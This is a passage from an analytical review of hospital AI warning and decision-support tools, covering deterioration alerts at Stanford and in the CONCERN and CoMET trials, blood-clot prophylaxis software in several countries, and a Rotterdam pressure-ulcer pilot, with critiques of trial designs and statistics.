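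Epic had tested the model without requiring any gap between the prediction and the event, but a warning minutes before a collapse leaves little time to act. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes how Stanford's team counted only events 6 to 18 hours after the prediction. They tested the model on 6,232 hospital stays from early 2020, 152 of which included such an event. Given one patient who deteriorated and one who did not, the model scored the deteriorating patient higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The team set the alert threshold at 65, where precision and recall were both 20%. Because the model was this weak, they hid the exact score so that nobody would read an 80 as much worse than a 70.

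When a patient reaches 65, the programme works as follows:

1. The patient's nurse and doctors get an alert on their phones at the same time, with the risk and the next steps.
2. The bedside nurse and the charge nurse, who runs the shift, examine the patient and judge whether the alert makes sense.
3. Within two hours, the nurse and a doctor hold a short structured meeting, known as a huddle, in person or by phone.
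4. They follow a checklist. They agree on the likely cause, check vital signs, oxygen needs, intravenous access and whether the patient should be resuscitated, decide on any changes to care, and settle what to do if the patient gets worse.
5. They record their decisions in the patient's record.

Staff have to hold the huddle even if they disagree with the prediction, but the programme does not require any particular treatment.

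*Using AI and Collaborative Workflows to Predict and Prevent Clinical Deterioration* (2023), an award application by the Stanford Medicine team that ran the project, covers the first 18 months on two units. Of 6,392 hospital stays, 601 had at least one alert, which is about one newly flagged patient a day. Staff documented the required steps about 70% of the time.

Nurses did most of this work. They contributed to every completed huddle, while doctors rarely filled in the form. Half of the residents who answered a survey said they took no action themselves after an alert, although 64% said the nurse then contacted them. Some residents had just seen the patient and thought another discussion was redundant.

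The alerts also changed task allocation. About 90% of the 30 nurses who answered a separate survey said the tool changed how they cared for patients. Bedside nurses checked flagged patients more often or more thoroughly, and charge nurses changed patient assignments. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, reports that nurses in a Canadian programme called CHARTwatch used risk information in the same two ways.

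### Ten correct alerts and forty missed events

Suppose 1,000 patients stay on the wards and 50 of them deteriorate. A recall of 20% means the model flags 10 of the 50 and misses the other 40. A precision of 20% means those 10 are a fifth of all alerts, so staff get 50 alerts, 40 of them false.

Stanford Medicine says that the programme met its goal of a 20% reduction in deterioration events, but doesn't describe the comparison behind that figure. On the figures above, the model flagged 10 of 50 events, so the alerts could achieve this reduction only if the huddles prevented all 10. Warnings outside the 6-to-18-hour window may also have helped, or staff may have taken better care of patients the model never flagged. The fall could also have had other causes.

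The alerts may also have been less precise in use than in testing. Precision and recall were equal in the 2020 test, which implies that about 2.4% of stays had alerts, the same share as had deteriorations. In the pilot, 9.4% of stays had an alert. If deterioration was equally common in the pilot and recall was still 20%, only about 5% of the alerts were right. But the pilot ran during the Covid-19 pandemic, when patients may have been sicker, and alerts may have been counted differently in the test and the pilot.

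Most clinicians in a focus group said they would want to know about a one-in-five risk, even though the model would miss four in five deteriorating patients. Stanford Medicine kept its existing checks because a model that missed so many patients could not replace them. If nurses were reassured by the absence of an alert, as some staff in Brisbane were by a score below the threshold, the harm to the 40 patients the model missed could outweigh the benefit to the 10 it flagged.

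*A novel use of AI for prediction of clinical deterioration* (Kauffman, Lazarević and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at a Toronto hospital for rehabilitation and longer-term care. Lowering the alert threshold raised recall from 54% to 81% but reduced precision from 79% to 47%. Both precision figures are much higher than Stanford's, partly because 22.6% of the Toronto patients deteriorated, about nine times the share in Stanford's test.

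### Patients just above and just below 65

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated the programme with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people on either side of an arbitrary cut-off, here a score of 65, instead of randomising them. If our patient with pneumonia reaches a highest score of 65.2, her team gets an alert. If her score stops at 64.8, perhaps because one pulse reading was slightly lower, her team does not. Patients this close to the cut-off should otherwise be alike, so the alert probably caused any sudden jump in outcomes at 65.

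To measure the jump, the researchers fit one line to the patients below the threshold and another to those above it:

event = a + τ × D + b × (x − 65) + c × D × (x − 65)

Here x is the patient's highest score, D is 1 if x is at least 65 and 0 otherwise, and a is the event rate that the lower line reaches at 65. The slopes are b below the threshold and b + c above it. The jump, τ, is the estimated effect for patients exactly at 65. Patients nearer the threshold get more weight. In the main analysis, the weight falls steadily from full at 65 to zero seven points away, a distance called the bandwidth.

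Of 9,938 adults admitted to four general medical units between January 2021 and November 2022, 963 had a highest score within seven points of the alert threshold of 65. The outcome was an escalation, meaning a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. For patients near the threshold, the alert programme reduced escalations by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1), or about one for every ten patients flagged. About 350 patients had a highest score between 65 and 72. If the effect held for all of them, about 36 avoided an escalation in 22 months, with a range from 3 to 70.

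The estimated fall in events is 10.4 percentage points, and it applies to patients at the threshold. *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration* (Armitage, 2024), a Stanford news article, instead calls it a 10.4% decrease among the 963 patients. The estimate does not show how patients who score 40 or 90 would fare. Staff may already know that a patient who scores 90 is in trouble, and one who scores 40 may have little risk to reduce.

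Several checks support the design. Age and the burden of other illnesses did not jump at 65. If huddles had worked fast enough to stop scores from climbing, patients would have clustered just above the threshold, but Gallo and colleagues found no sign of this. They also repeated the analysis on patients whose scores the software calculated but did not show to staff. The estimate for these patients was an increase of 2.7 points, and its interval (from a fall of 3.7 to a rise of 9.1) included zero, as expected if only the alert matters.

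The result is less robust when the analysis includes patients further from the threshold. At bandwidths above nine points, the confidence intervals include zero. Adding patients normally narrows an interval, so the estimate must have shrunk. Either the main estimate was partly due to chance, or straight lines fit the wider range badly. Fitting curves with a bandwidth of about ten points gave a reduction of 14.3 points (2.6 to 26.0), which favours the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

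Deaths did not change significantly. The estimate was a fall of 0.4 points, and the interval ran from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6, so the study could have missed a large effect in either direction.

The main outcome is also weak because it depends on staff decisions to call a rapid response team or transfer a patient to intensive care. If a huddle brings a doctor to the bedside, the nurse may not need to call the response team, and the count of escalations falls even if the patient is just as ill. That could be a better use of people's time or a dangerous delay, and the figures on deaths are too uncertain to show which.

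### The model or the conversation

Gallo and colleagues evaluated the model, the alert and the huddle together, so their study cannot show which part produced the effect. Ron Li, the senior author, told Armitage that the intervention "is basically a conversation that otherwise may not have happened".

There is a good case for his view. Doctors often told the project team that they already knew about the risk, yet many had not taken the steps it called for. Interviews before the programme showed that nurses and other staff often did not feel able to act when they disagreed with a doctor about a patient's risk. The alert gave them a reason to call without first having to persuade the doctor. If this is what helped, a much simpler trigger, such as a NEWS2 threshold, might work as well.

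The model still determined which patients the staff discussed. In the example of 1,000 patients, a team would need 200 huddles to include 10 patients who were about to deteriorate if it picked patients at random, but only 50 if it used the model. The nurse's extra checks could also have helped without any huddle.

Holdsworth and colleagues had planned a study that could have separated some of these effects. Doctors on all six general medical units would get the alerts first, and nurses would then join one unit at a time, so the change after they joined would show what their involvement added. The later evaluation covered only the version with both doctors and nurses. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the conversation, a hospital would need some wards to hold the same huddles for patients chosen in another way, such as because a nurse was worried about them.

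Another health system, RWJBarnabas Health, uses the same Epic model but alerts its rapid response team instead when a patient is in the highest-risk category, according to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*. This spares the ward false alarms but gives the bedside nurse no new reason to talk to the doctor. A trial comparing the two arrangements would be more useful to hospitals than another test of the model's accuracy.

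### A warning built from nurses' charting

Doctors at Stanford often knew the information the alert was based on, but the CONCERN early-warning system uses information that doctors rarely see. A worried nurse may measure a patient's blood pressure before it is due or write a comment next to a reading. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* notes that colleagues seldom look at these comments. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a value in red or clip a coloured sheet to the front, but the electronic record has nothing as visible.

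CONCERN's model uses patterns such as how often and when nurses record observations to estimate the risk of deterioration over the next 24 hours. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon next to the patient's name, which all the patient's nurses and prescribers can see. The icon does not interrupt anyone, and the hospitals kept their existing rules on escalation. Most summaries omit impressions that a nurse has not charted, but CONCERN may capture part of them from the way she charts. A simpler option is to ask nurses directly. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* cites evidence that a Dutch score based on nurses' worry improves the identification of patients at risk.

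Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 wards and intensive care units in four American hospitals to show the icon or not. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in April 2025. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in units with the icon and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death was 36% lower with the icon (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). Unexpected transfers to intensive care were 25% more common with the icon.

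Rossetti and colleagues think that patients reached intensive care earlier, when treatment could still help. If so, the rise in transfers was a success in this trial, although a fall counted as a success at Stanford. A change in transfers is not good or bad in itself, so researchers should judge it together with deaths.

The fall in deaths is the most encouraging result from any of these ward trials, but there are four reasons for caution:

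- **Intensive care units.** By chance, 12 of the 37 units without the icon were intensive care units, compared with 9 of the 37 with it. The adjusted analysis allows for this, but the raw percentages do not. A 36% reduction from 0.95% is one death avoided per 300 patients or so.
- **Deaths after another event.** The analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first bad event. It left out patients who died after an unexpected transfer, and the icon increased transfers. At the usual-care rates, the icon group would have had about 314 counted deaths and 447 transfers, and it actually had 181 and 505. Even if all 58 extra transfers ended in uncounted deaths, they would explain fewer than half of the 133 missing deaths.
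- **Resuscitation orders.** The trial excluded patients who had an order not to resuscitate before any of the events it counted. If a red icon led teams to discuss resuscitation sooner, some patients who were likely to die would have dropped out of the icon group's figures.
- **Patients who moved.** Patients often moved between units with and without the icon. The analysis assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift, even if an earlier warning elsewhere had shaped the patient's care.

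Counting all deaths by the unit where each patient was first admitted would deal with most of these problems. The first report gave a length of stay 0.914 times that of usual care, but a 2026 correction raised the ratio to 0.96, which more than halves the reduction.

### Trials with no clear benefit

Two trials of predictive models have not shown a benefit. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014), researchers randomised 571 patients on eight medical units at Barnes-Jewish Hospital. The software sent alerts to the rapid response team for half of the patients and hid them for the rest. Of the patients whose alerts were sent, 17.8% moved to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden. With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a real difference of five percentage points.

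Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, tested CoMET, a display that shows how each patient's risk is changing. They randomised beds on a ward for heart patients, covering 10,422 visits, and did not require any specific response to the display. Staff evidently found it useful, or at least reassuring, because they tended to move patients they thought were sicker into beds that had it. This made the comparison unreliable.

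A made-up example shows how much this can distort the results. Suppose the groups with and without the display each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are very ill, with a 30% risk of an event, and 900 are healthier, with a 2% risk. Each group should have 48 events. Now suppose staff move 20 very ill patients into beds with the display and 20 healthier patients out of them. The display group should then have about 54 events and the other group about 42, so a display with no effect would appear to raise the event rate by more than a quarter.

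*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined the randomised trials available by July 2026. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths or transfers than with standard care.

| Type of warning | Deaths, odds ratio (95% interval) | Unplanned transfers to intensive care, odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules or scores | 0.91 (0.35 to 2.30) | 1.20 (0.56 to 2.59) |
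| Predictive models | 1.22 (0.61 to 2.31) | 0.95 (0.58 to 1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring of vital signs | 0.70 (0.36 to 1.29) | 0.70 (0.37 to 1.28) |

Every interval includes 1. The estimate for predictive models leans towards more deaths, but its interval runs from 39% lower odds of death to more than double the odds. It rests on the 2014 trial and CoMET, and Yin and colleagues judged CoMET to be at high risk of bias because of the bed moves. They reported CONCERN separately because its results mix ordinary wards with intensive care. Their averages are therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to abandon or buy predictive warnings. No trial has directly compared the three types.

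### Groups that depend on who responded

Some studies with larger benefits compare patients whose staff acted on a warning with patients whose staff did not. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed 2,906 ward patients who triggered an alert. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours, and 1.06% of this group had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest.

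This comparison probably makes the software look more effective than it is. Better-staffed wards respond to more alerts and may also give better care in other ways. Timing is also a problem, because a patient whose heart stops two hours after the alert, before anyone has come, would probably be counted in the no-response group, while patients in the other group had to go without an arrest until staff responded. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a stronger test in several Korean hospitals, in which wards or hospitals start using a cardiac arrest warning in random order.

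Older studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have similar problems. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, one often-cited system was associated with 18.7% fewer deaths among patients whose staff confirmed the alert within three hours than among other patients with alerts. The review rates this study at serious risk of bias because staff may respond faster to patients who are obviously ill. Another sepsis model was associated with 17% fewer deaths in a before-and-after comparison. That study adjusted for changes in the patients and for existing trends but could not rule out that other improvements at the same time contributed.

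*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) describes hourly warnings that the health system Kaiser Permanente introduced at 21 hospitals. Alerts started at an 8% risk of deterioration within 12 hours, compared with 20% within 6 to 18 hours at Stanford. Gallo and colleagues list the study among those whose designs leave them open to bias. The study helped make such systems common, but it is weaker evidence than CONCERN that they save lives.

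### Randomising patients, beds or wards

Trials that randomise individual patients can overstate the benefit of AI warnings, because the same nurses look after patients with and without alerts. This design is standard for drugs, where one patient's tablet does not affect the patient in the next bed. Suppose 18% of high-risk patients on a ward normally need intensive care, and alerts for half of them draw nurses to those bedsides. The rate falls to 16% for patients with alerts but rises to 20% for the others, who get less attention. The trial would find a benefit of four percentage points, although the overall rate is still 18%.

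A trial can also underestimate the benefit of alerts. If nurses learn from the alerts what to look for, the rate might fall to 15% for patients with alerts and 16% for those without. The trial would find a benefit of one point, although the average gain on the ward was 2.5 points. The 2014 trial could have missed a gain of this kind. Better working relationships between nurses and doctors would also help both groups, and that gain would not appear in the comparison.

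Regression discontinuity has the same weakness. At Stanford, patients with scores of 64 and 66 shared wards and staff. If huddles about the patient at 66 took nurses' time from the patient at 64, the jump at the threshold would overstate the benefit. Researchers could look for this by comparing escalations among patients just below 65 before and after the programme began.

Randomising whole wards captures these effects, but it is expensive. Patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, because they share staff and have similar illnesses, so each extra patient adds less information. The number of patients needed goes up by a factor called the design effect:

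design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per ward, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between wards. Suppose a trial aims to detect a fall in deterioration from 5% to 4%, the most that Stanford's alerts could achieve in the earlier example. If it randomised individual patients, it would need about 6,700 in each group. If it randomised wards of 1,000 patients each, it would need about twice as many patients with ρ of 0.001, or 14 wards per group. With ρ of 0.01, it would need 11 times as many, or about 74 wards per group, making the trial twice the size of CONCERN.

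Even then, practices can spread from one group to the other. Holdsworth and colleagues explain that Stanford's nurses each work on one unit, but its doctors have patients on all six, so a doctor who gets used to huddles on one unit may start holding them on another. Randomising hospitals would prevent this, but would need still more patients. Another design has the groups swap partway through, as in *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients*, an older study on eight wards, but staff do not forget what they learned from the alerts when the software is turned off.

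### Do tools built into the workflow beat passive alerts?

In *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials. Among 15 tools for prediction or decision support, they saw a clear difference between tools built into clinical work and those that delivered passive alerts. They write that the tools with little or no effect gave clinicians an alert or an extra risk score to act on, but did not change how the work was done.

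Some of their examples support this. In a trial with 20,506 patients, a model identified people likely to benefit from a conversation about serious illness and prompted clinicians to have one. The share of patients with a documented conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. By contrast, a system that suggested missing diagnoses found 4.6 times as many, but clinicians accepted only 22.1% of the alerts and the quality of care did not measurably improve. Giving clinicians a model's risk estimates for surgical patients did not significantly improve their own predictions of complications.

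However, Ceccarelli and colleagues sorted the tools into categories after the trials had finished. Their totals for the 15 tools add up to 16, so at least one result is in the wrong place or counted twice. Their most striking example of a built-in tool had 38% lower odds of death from pneumonia, but they rated it at high risk of bias. The conversation trial measured the step that the software prompted, so it shows that a built-in tool can get a step done, as trials of blood-clot prevention also try to show, but not that patients live longer as a result.

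The word "passive" also causes confusion. Ceccarelli and colleagues use it for tools whose alerts may interrupt clinicians and need a response. The tools in the CONCERN and CoMET trials were passive in the opposite sense, because they appeared on a screen without interrupting anyone. The ward studies fit neither version of the rule well.

| Programme | Who got the warning | Built into the workflow? | Main result |
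|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Nurse and doctor together | Yes, with a required huddle | Fewer escalations, effect on deaths unclear |
| CONCERN | The patient's whole team | No, only an icon | Fewer deaths, more transfers to intensive care |
| CoMET | Staff who looked at the display | No, only a display | No reliable comparison |
| 2014 trial | Rapid response team | Partly, as it went to the people who respond | No difference in transfers to intensive care |

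CONCERN has the best evidence of fewer deaths even though it did not require a response, which suggests that a required response is not essential. Its warning may have worked without a huddle because it told doctors something they did not know, while Stanford's alert may have needed one because doctors often already knew the risk. At Stanford and in CONCERN, both nurses and doctors saw the warning, whereas the 2014 trial sent it to a separate team. The four programmes differ in their models, patients, designs and outcomes, so either pattern could be a coincidence.

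A built-in tool also adds work, so a trial against usual care tests the software and the added staff time together. If a huddle takes a nurse, a charge nurse and a doctor ten minutes each, the 50 alerts per 1,000 patients take 25 hours of staff time. At Stanford's estimate of one escalation avoided for every ten alerts, avoiding one takes five hours. That is a good use of time if it spares a patient a stay in intensive care, but less so if it only replaces a call to the response team.

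To test the claim directly, a hospital group could give every ward the same model and randomise wards to an icon alone or an icon plus a required huddle. The researchers should log the time staff spend on huddles and count all deaths on the ward, including those of patients the model never flagged, who get less care if the huddles take nurses away from them.

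## Trials and pilots on compliance with preventive protocols

A preventive protocol is an agreed set of steps to prevent a complication such as a blood clot or pressure ulcer. It tells staff in advance what to do, unlike a warning that a patient is getting worse, so researchers can count how often they do it. Compliance is the share of patients due a step who receive it correctly and on time. Software that raises compliance should reduce complications, but in studies of blood clots, clot rates often do not fall when compliance rises, partly because of how hospitals count clots.

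### Why staff miss steps they agree with

Software is good at reminding people, so it matters how often clinicians skip protocol steps because they forget. Yildirim, Zlotnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care*, observed care for 47 hours in three American intensive care units and interviewed nurses and respiratory therapists, the specialists who manage ventilators. They studied Wake Up and Breathe, a protocol for getting patients off the ventilator. Each morning, the nurse stops the patient's sedation to see whether the patient can tolerate being awake. The therapist then withdraws the ventilator's support to see whether the patient can breathe alone, and the team decides whether to remove the breathing tube. In trials, the protocol shortened time on the ventilator and reduced deaths, but in ordinary practice, often fewer than half of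 eligible patients get both steps.

The researchers never saw staff carry out the protocol as written, although few staff disagreed with it. Staff were often unsure whether it applied to a particular patient. The criteria include vague terms such as "hemodynamic instability" (unstable blood pressure or circulation), and a therapist who sees a fast pulse may not know that this is normal for the patient. Nurses also disagreed about which drugs count as sedation.

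Nobody was clearly responsible for the timing. One or two therapists cover all 16 to 20 patients on a unit, and each visits them in a different order. Nurses did not want to wake a frightened patient with a tube in the throat without knowing when the therapist would come. Some therapists didn't wait for the nurse and tested patients who were still sedated. Others on the team waited to ask the doctor on the morning round, by which time the best moment had usually passed.

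Nurses start at 7 am and spend about half an hour on handover, and rounds begin at about 9. A half-hour waking test and an hour-long breathing test would fill the 90 minutes in between, and nurses also have all their other morning work to do. Yildirim and colleagues liken the situation to procrastination, in which busy people do the tasks they are sure about first. The record system did prompt staff about the protocol, but only at around 9 am, when they should already have finished it.

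The system also recorded compliance inaccurately. It did not count a test done in the afternoon if the therapist had recorded a reason for delay that morning. It also did not count cases where a nurse stopped sedation and never restarted it because the patient coped well, since the software expected both a start and a stop. It probably overcounted compliance in other cases, because a nurse who stopped only some of the sedatives could still tick the box.

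Nurses and therapists have separate checklist items, so neither gets credit for coordinating. Suppose the nurse stops sedation for 70% of eligible patients and the therapist tests breathing in 70%, each choosing patients independently. Then 0.70 × 0.70 = 49% of patients get both steps. If they chose the same patients, 70% would get both without anyone doing more tests.

### Fewer clots in Shanghai, but no more prevention

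Patients who lie still for days can develop clots in the deep veins, usually in the legs. A clot that breaks off and lodges in the lungs can kill. Doctors call both conditions venous thromboembolism. Prevention, or prophylaxis, means low doses of a drug that slows clotting, devices that squeeze the legs, or both. The drugs can cause bleeding, so doctors have to weigh that risk against the risk of a clot.

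Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence clinical assistant decision support system*, randomised 19,785 adults at a Shanghai hospital to usual care or usual care plus AI. The software used a language-processing model to extract relevant facts from each patient's record. It scored the risks of clotting and bleeding every six hours and whenever a doctor opened the record. If the clotting risk was high, a pop-up recommended drugs, devices or tests to the doctor. The software also warned doctors who prescribed an anti-clotting drug to someone likely to bleed.

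There were 49 clots among 9,890 patients with usual care and 27 among 9,895 with AI, a reduction of 46%. But similar shares of patients received any prophylaxis, 3.93% with usual care and 3.87% with AI. Among patients at intermediate or high risk of clots, 76 (3.09%) received appropriate prophylaxis with usual care and 84 (3.27%) with AI. Even if prophylaxis prevented a clot in each of the eight additional patients, that would explain only eight of the 22 fewer clots in the AI group.

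Chance probably made the benefit look larger than it was. If the software did nothing, 76 clots would split this unevenly in only about one trial in 60, but five more clots in the AI group would have made the difference statistically insignificant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 12% to a 66% reduction in the odds of a clot. Sonderman and Wells (2023), in *Closing the Gap in VTE Prophylaxis*, put the effect of preventive drugs at about 30%. By that figure, a 46% fall is more than the drugs would achieve if everyone in the AI group took them and nobody in the other group did. Devices could add to the effect, but a true benefit nearer the 12% end of the interval is more plausible.

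A bigger problem is that Huang and colleagues counted only the prophylaxis patients received within 24 hours of admission, although the average stay was almost eight days. The software assigned patients to groups at 6 am on the day after they arrived, so if someone was admitted at noon, the alerts had only six hours to affect the count. The nearly identical rates therefore mostly reflect care given before the alerts began, and are weak evidence for Huang and colleagues' explanation that many doctors did not follow the advice.

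Later prevention could have differed between the groups. Huang and colleagues report that device use rose 24% with AI, which was not statistically significant, and that the intensity of drug use rose 10%. The 24% rise doesn't match their 24-hour figures, in which 33 patients had devices alone with usual care and 39 with AI, so it may cover a longer period.

The same doctors treated both groups and might have started applying the advice to everyone. That could hide a difference in prophylaxis, but it would shrink the difference in clots as well, so it cannot explain why the groups differed only in clots. There is also little sign that it happened, since clots affected 0.50% of the usual-care group, close to the hospital's 0.55% in 2019.

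The software may also have prompted some other useful action. It recommended blood tests and ultrasound scans for certain patients, but the two groups had similar numbers of tests. Nurses might have got flagged patients out of bed sooner, though the pop-ups went to doctors and nobody measured this. The most likely explanation is that prevention after the first day had a modest real benefit, and chance made it look larger. The hospital could check this by counting the orders and doses for each patient's whole stay.

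### Rule-based tools in New York and Michigan

Hospitals have also tested tools that apply a fixed scoring rule. The American College of Cardiology's *Universal EHRs Clinical Decision Support for Thromboprophylaxis* summarises a trial that ran at four New York hospitals from December 2020 to January 2022. Two of the hospitals used the tool and the other two did not. *Integrating Clinical Decision Support Into Electronic Health Record Systems* describes how the tool appears in a doctor's admission notes, ordering screen and discharge summary.

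Unlike in Shanghai, compliance clearly differed between hospitals with the tool and those without it. In hospital, 80.1% of patients received appropriate prophylaxis where the tool was used, compared with 72.5% elsewhere. At discharge the figures were 13.6% and 7.5%. Blood clots in the veins occurred in 2.7% of patients at hospitals with the tool and 3.3% at the others.

The increase in prophylaxis seems too small to explain the whole reduction in clots. Per 1,000 patients, 76 more received appropriate prophylaxis and six fewer had a clot. If prophylaxis prevents 30% of clots, treating those 76 patients should have prevented about one clot, or less than two after counting the extra prescriptions at discharge. The rest of the reduction could be due to chance or a difference between the hospitals.

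At the hospitals with the tool, 9.1% of patients died, compared with 7.0% at the others, a difference of 21 deaths per 1,000 patients. This suggests that the hospitals differed in ways other than the tool. Major bleeding was rare and similar in both groups, so the drugs are an unlikely cause. The trial ran during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the hospitals with the tool may have had sicker patients. With only two hospitals on each side, no statistical adjustment can fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the hospital. If differences between the hospitals caused the extra deaths, they could also explain a difference of a few clots.

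Bahl, Moote and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Clinical Decision Support*, instead studied one health system over time. Between 2008 and 2016, the University of Michigan's hospitals alternated between asking doctors to fill in a checklist of clot risks and requiring it. The mandatory version used a hard stop, a screen that doctors could not pass until they completed the checklist. The study covers 223,405 patients.

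| Period | Checklist | Patients assessed | Clots in hospital | Clots in the 90 days after discharge | All clots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | Voluntary | 42.4% | 0.55% | 0.56% | 1.11% |
| 2009–14 | Mandatory | 91.5% | 0.33% | 0.59% | 0.92% |
| 2014–15 | Voluntary | 91.5% | 0.41% | 0.72% | 1.13% |
| 2015–16 | Mandatory | 97.7% | 0.27% | 0.80% | 1.07% |

The share of patients with orders for the recommended prophylaxis rose by 10.6 percentage points when the checklist became mandatory and fell by 11.2 points when it became voluntary again. Bahl and colleagues conclude that the mandatory version works better. The rise supports this conclusion, but the drop is harder to interpret because doctors still assessed 91.5% of patients after the requirement ended. Michigan had also just replaced its record system, which may have caused the drop. When the requirement returned a year later, prescribing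 hardly changed.

Over the eight years, compliance rose from 65% to 79% and clots in hospital halved, but the total number of clots hardly fell because more of them appeared after discharge. Michigan followed guidelines that recommended stopping prophylaxis at discharge for most patients. If hospital stays also got shorter over those years, some clots would have appeared after discharge instead of in hospital. The Shanghai trial counted only clots in hospital, so it could have missed a shift of this kind.

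Michigan's measure of compliance is also flawed because it compares the order with the risk level the doctor recorded. That level matched the one calculated from hospital data for only about half of patients, and when the two differed, the doctor's was usually lower. A doctor who underestimated the risk and then prescribed too little counted as compliant.

### Compliance also means leaving drugs out

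In some hospitals, giving prophylaxis to patients who do not need it is a more common mistake than withholding it from those who do. Gunaratne, Schulte and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Risk Assessment Model for Venous Thromboembolism*, examined 131,441 admissions to ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals. Doctors there enter 12 risk factors when admitting a patient, and a statistical model calculates the chance of a clot within 14 days. The model recommends a preventive drug if the chance is above 0.75%. The tool has a hard stop meant to prevent doctors from skipping it, but 10% of patients had no score on record, so some doctors had found a way around it.

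Doctors ordered prophylactic drugs for 96% of patients whom the model rated high-risk and 37% of those it rated low-risk. That left 609 high-risk patients without an order, while 37,573 low-risk patients had one they probably did not need. Doctors ordered the drugs for 44% of patients when they used the model and for 73% when they did not. The model may have caused some of that difference, but the doctors who bypassed it may already have been prescribing to nearly everyone.

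Gunaratne and colleagues contrast this with three earlier studies, in which an alert appeared after a doctor had left out prophylaxis for a high-risk patient. Doctors acted on 30% to 38% of those alerts. Gunaratne and colleagues attribute the difference to people being more open to advice before they have made up their minds. This is plausible, but nobody has directly compared the two approaches. In a follow-up to the earlier work, a person paged the senior doctor instead of relying on a computer alert, and 46% of patients then received prophylaxis.

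### The VTE-AI trial

*AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism* (Walsh, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for VTE-AI, a randomised trial under way at one urban and three rural hospitals in Tennessee. The trial tests a machine-learning model that predicts blood clots. The model uses 25 items already in the patient's record, such as blood tests, heart rate and whether the patient has a catheter in a large vein, so doctors don't have to enter any data. In testing, it ranked a patient who had a clot above one who did not 89% of the time.

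From a patient's second day in hospital, an alert appears when a doctor opens the ordering screen if the patient's estimated risk is above 3.6%, they have no order for a preventive drug and their record gives no reason to avoid one. The doctor can order the drug, record a reason not to, disagree with the alert, or dismiss it until the next day. The trial randomly assigns half of hospital stays to the alert and half to usual care.

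The alert comes after doctors have filled in the admission orders, as in the earlier studies with low response rates. But these hospitals already ask doctors to order prophylaxis or record an exception. If a patient has neither, the doctor probably forgot, and a reminder should work better in that case than when a doctor has decided against prophylaxis.

The trial may still be too small. Walsh and colleagues aim for 2,236 stays, enough to detect a fall in clots from 4.3% to 2.2%. But if drugs prevent 30% of clots, the rate would fall only to about 3.0%, even if doctors followed every alert. The trial would have a little over a one-in-three chance of detecting that fall, and would need about three times the planned number of stays for an 80% chance. If doctors followed a third of the alerts, it would need about 30 times the planned number.

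The published plan lists bleeding, readmissions and length of stay as secondary outcomes, but not the share of patients who receive prophylaxis. Without that figure, a fall in clots would raise the same question as in Shanghai, and no change could mean either that doctors ignored the alert or that the drugs made little difference to these patients. The hospitals' records contain the prophylaxis orders, so Walsh and colleagues could add this measure.

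According to Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces trial registry entries, the trial enrolled its first patient on 17 December 2025 and is due to finish collecting its main outcome on 16 December 2026. The entry lists an alert threshold of 5%, not 3.6%, which would mean fewer alerts. PlainTrial's *AI-driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism*, another copy of the registry entry, lists the trial as still recruiting. Vanderbilt University Medical Center expects results in 2027 (*AI recruited to lower leading cause of preventable hospital deaths*, 2025).

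### Pressure ulcers in Rotterdam

Pressure ulcers are wounds that form where the body presses on a bed, chair or device for too long. Nurses do most of the work of preventing them, through repeated small steps such as turning the patient and checking the skin. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice With Decubitus Risk Prediction Alerts* (Spoon, de Vroed and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week pilot on three wards of a Rotterdam hospital in 2023. A machine-learning model called DRAAI, Dutch for "turn", estimated each patient's risk every morning from their record. In earlier testing, it had ranked patients by risk better than the questionnaire the nurses had been using.

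Nurses reviewed the list together at the daily stand-up meeting on a computer they wheeled in. It showed which patients were at risk and whether each already had a nursing care plan for preventing pressure ulcers. The model flagged 128 of 428 patients, and nurses wrote plans for 101 of those 128 (79%).

| When nurses wrote the plan | Flagged patients |
|---|---|
| Before the first alert | 29 |
| Within 24 hours after it | 40 |
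| 24 to 48 hours after it | 14 |
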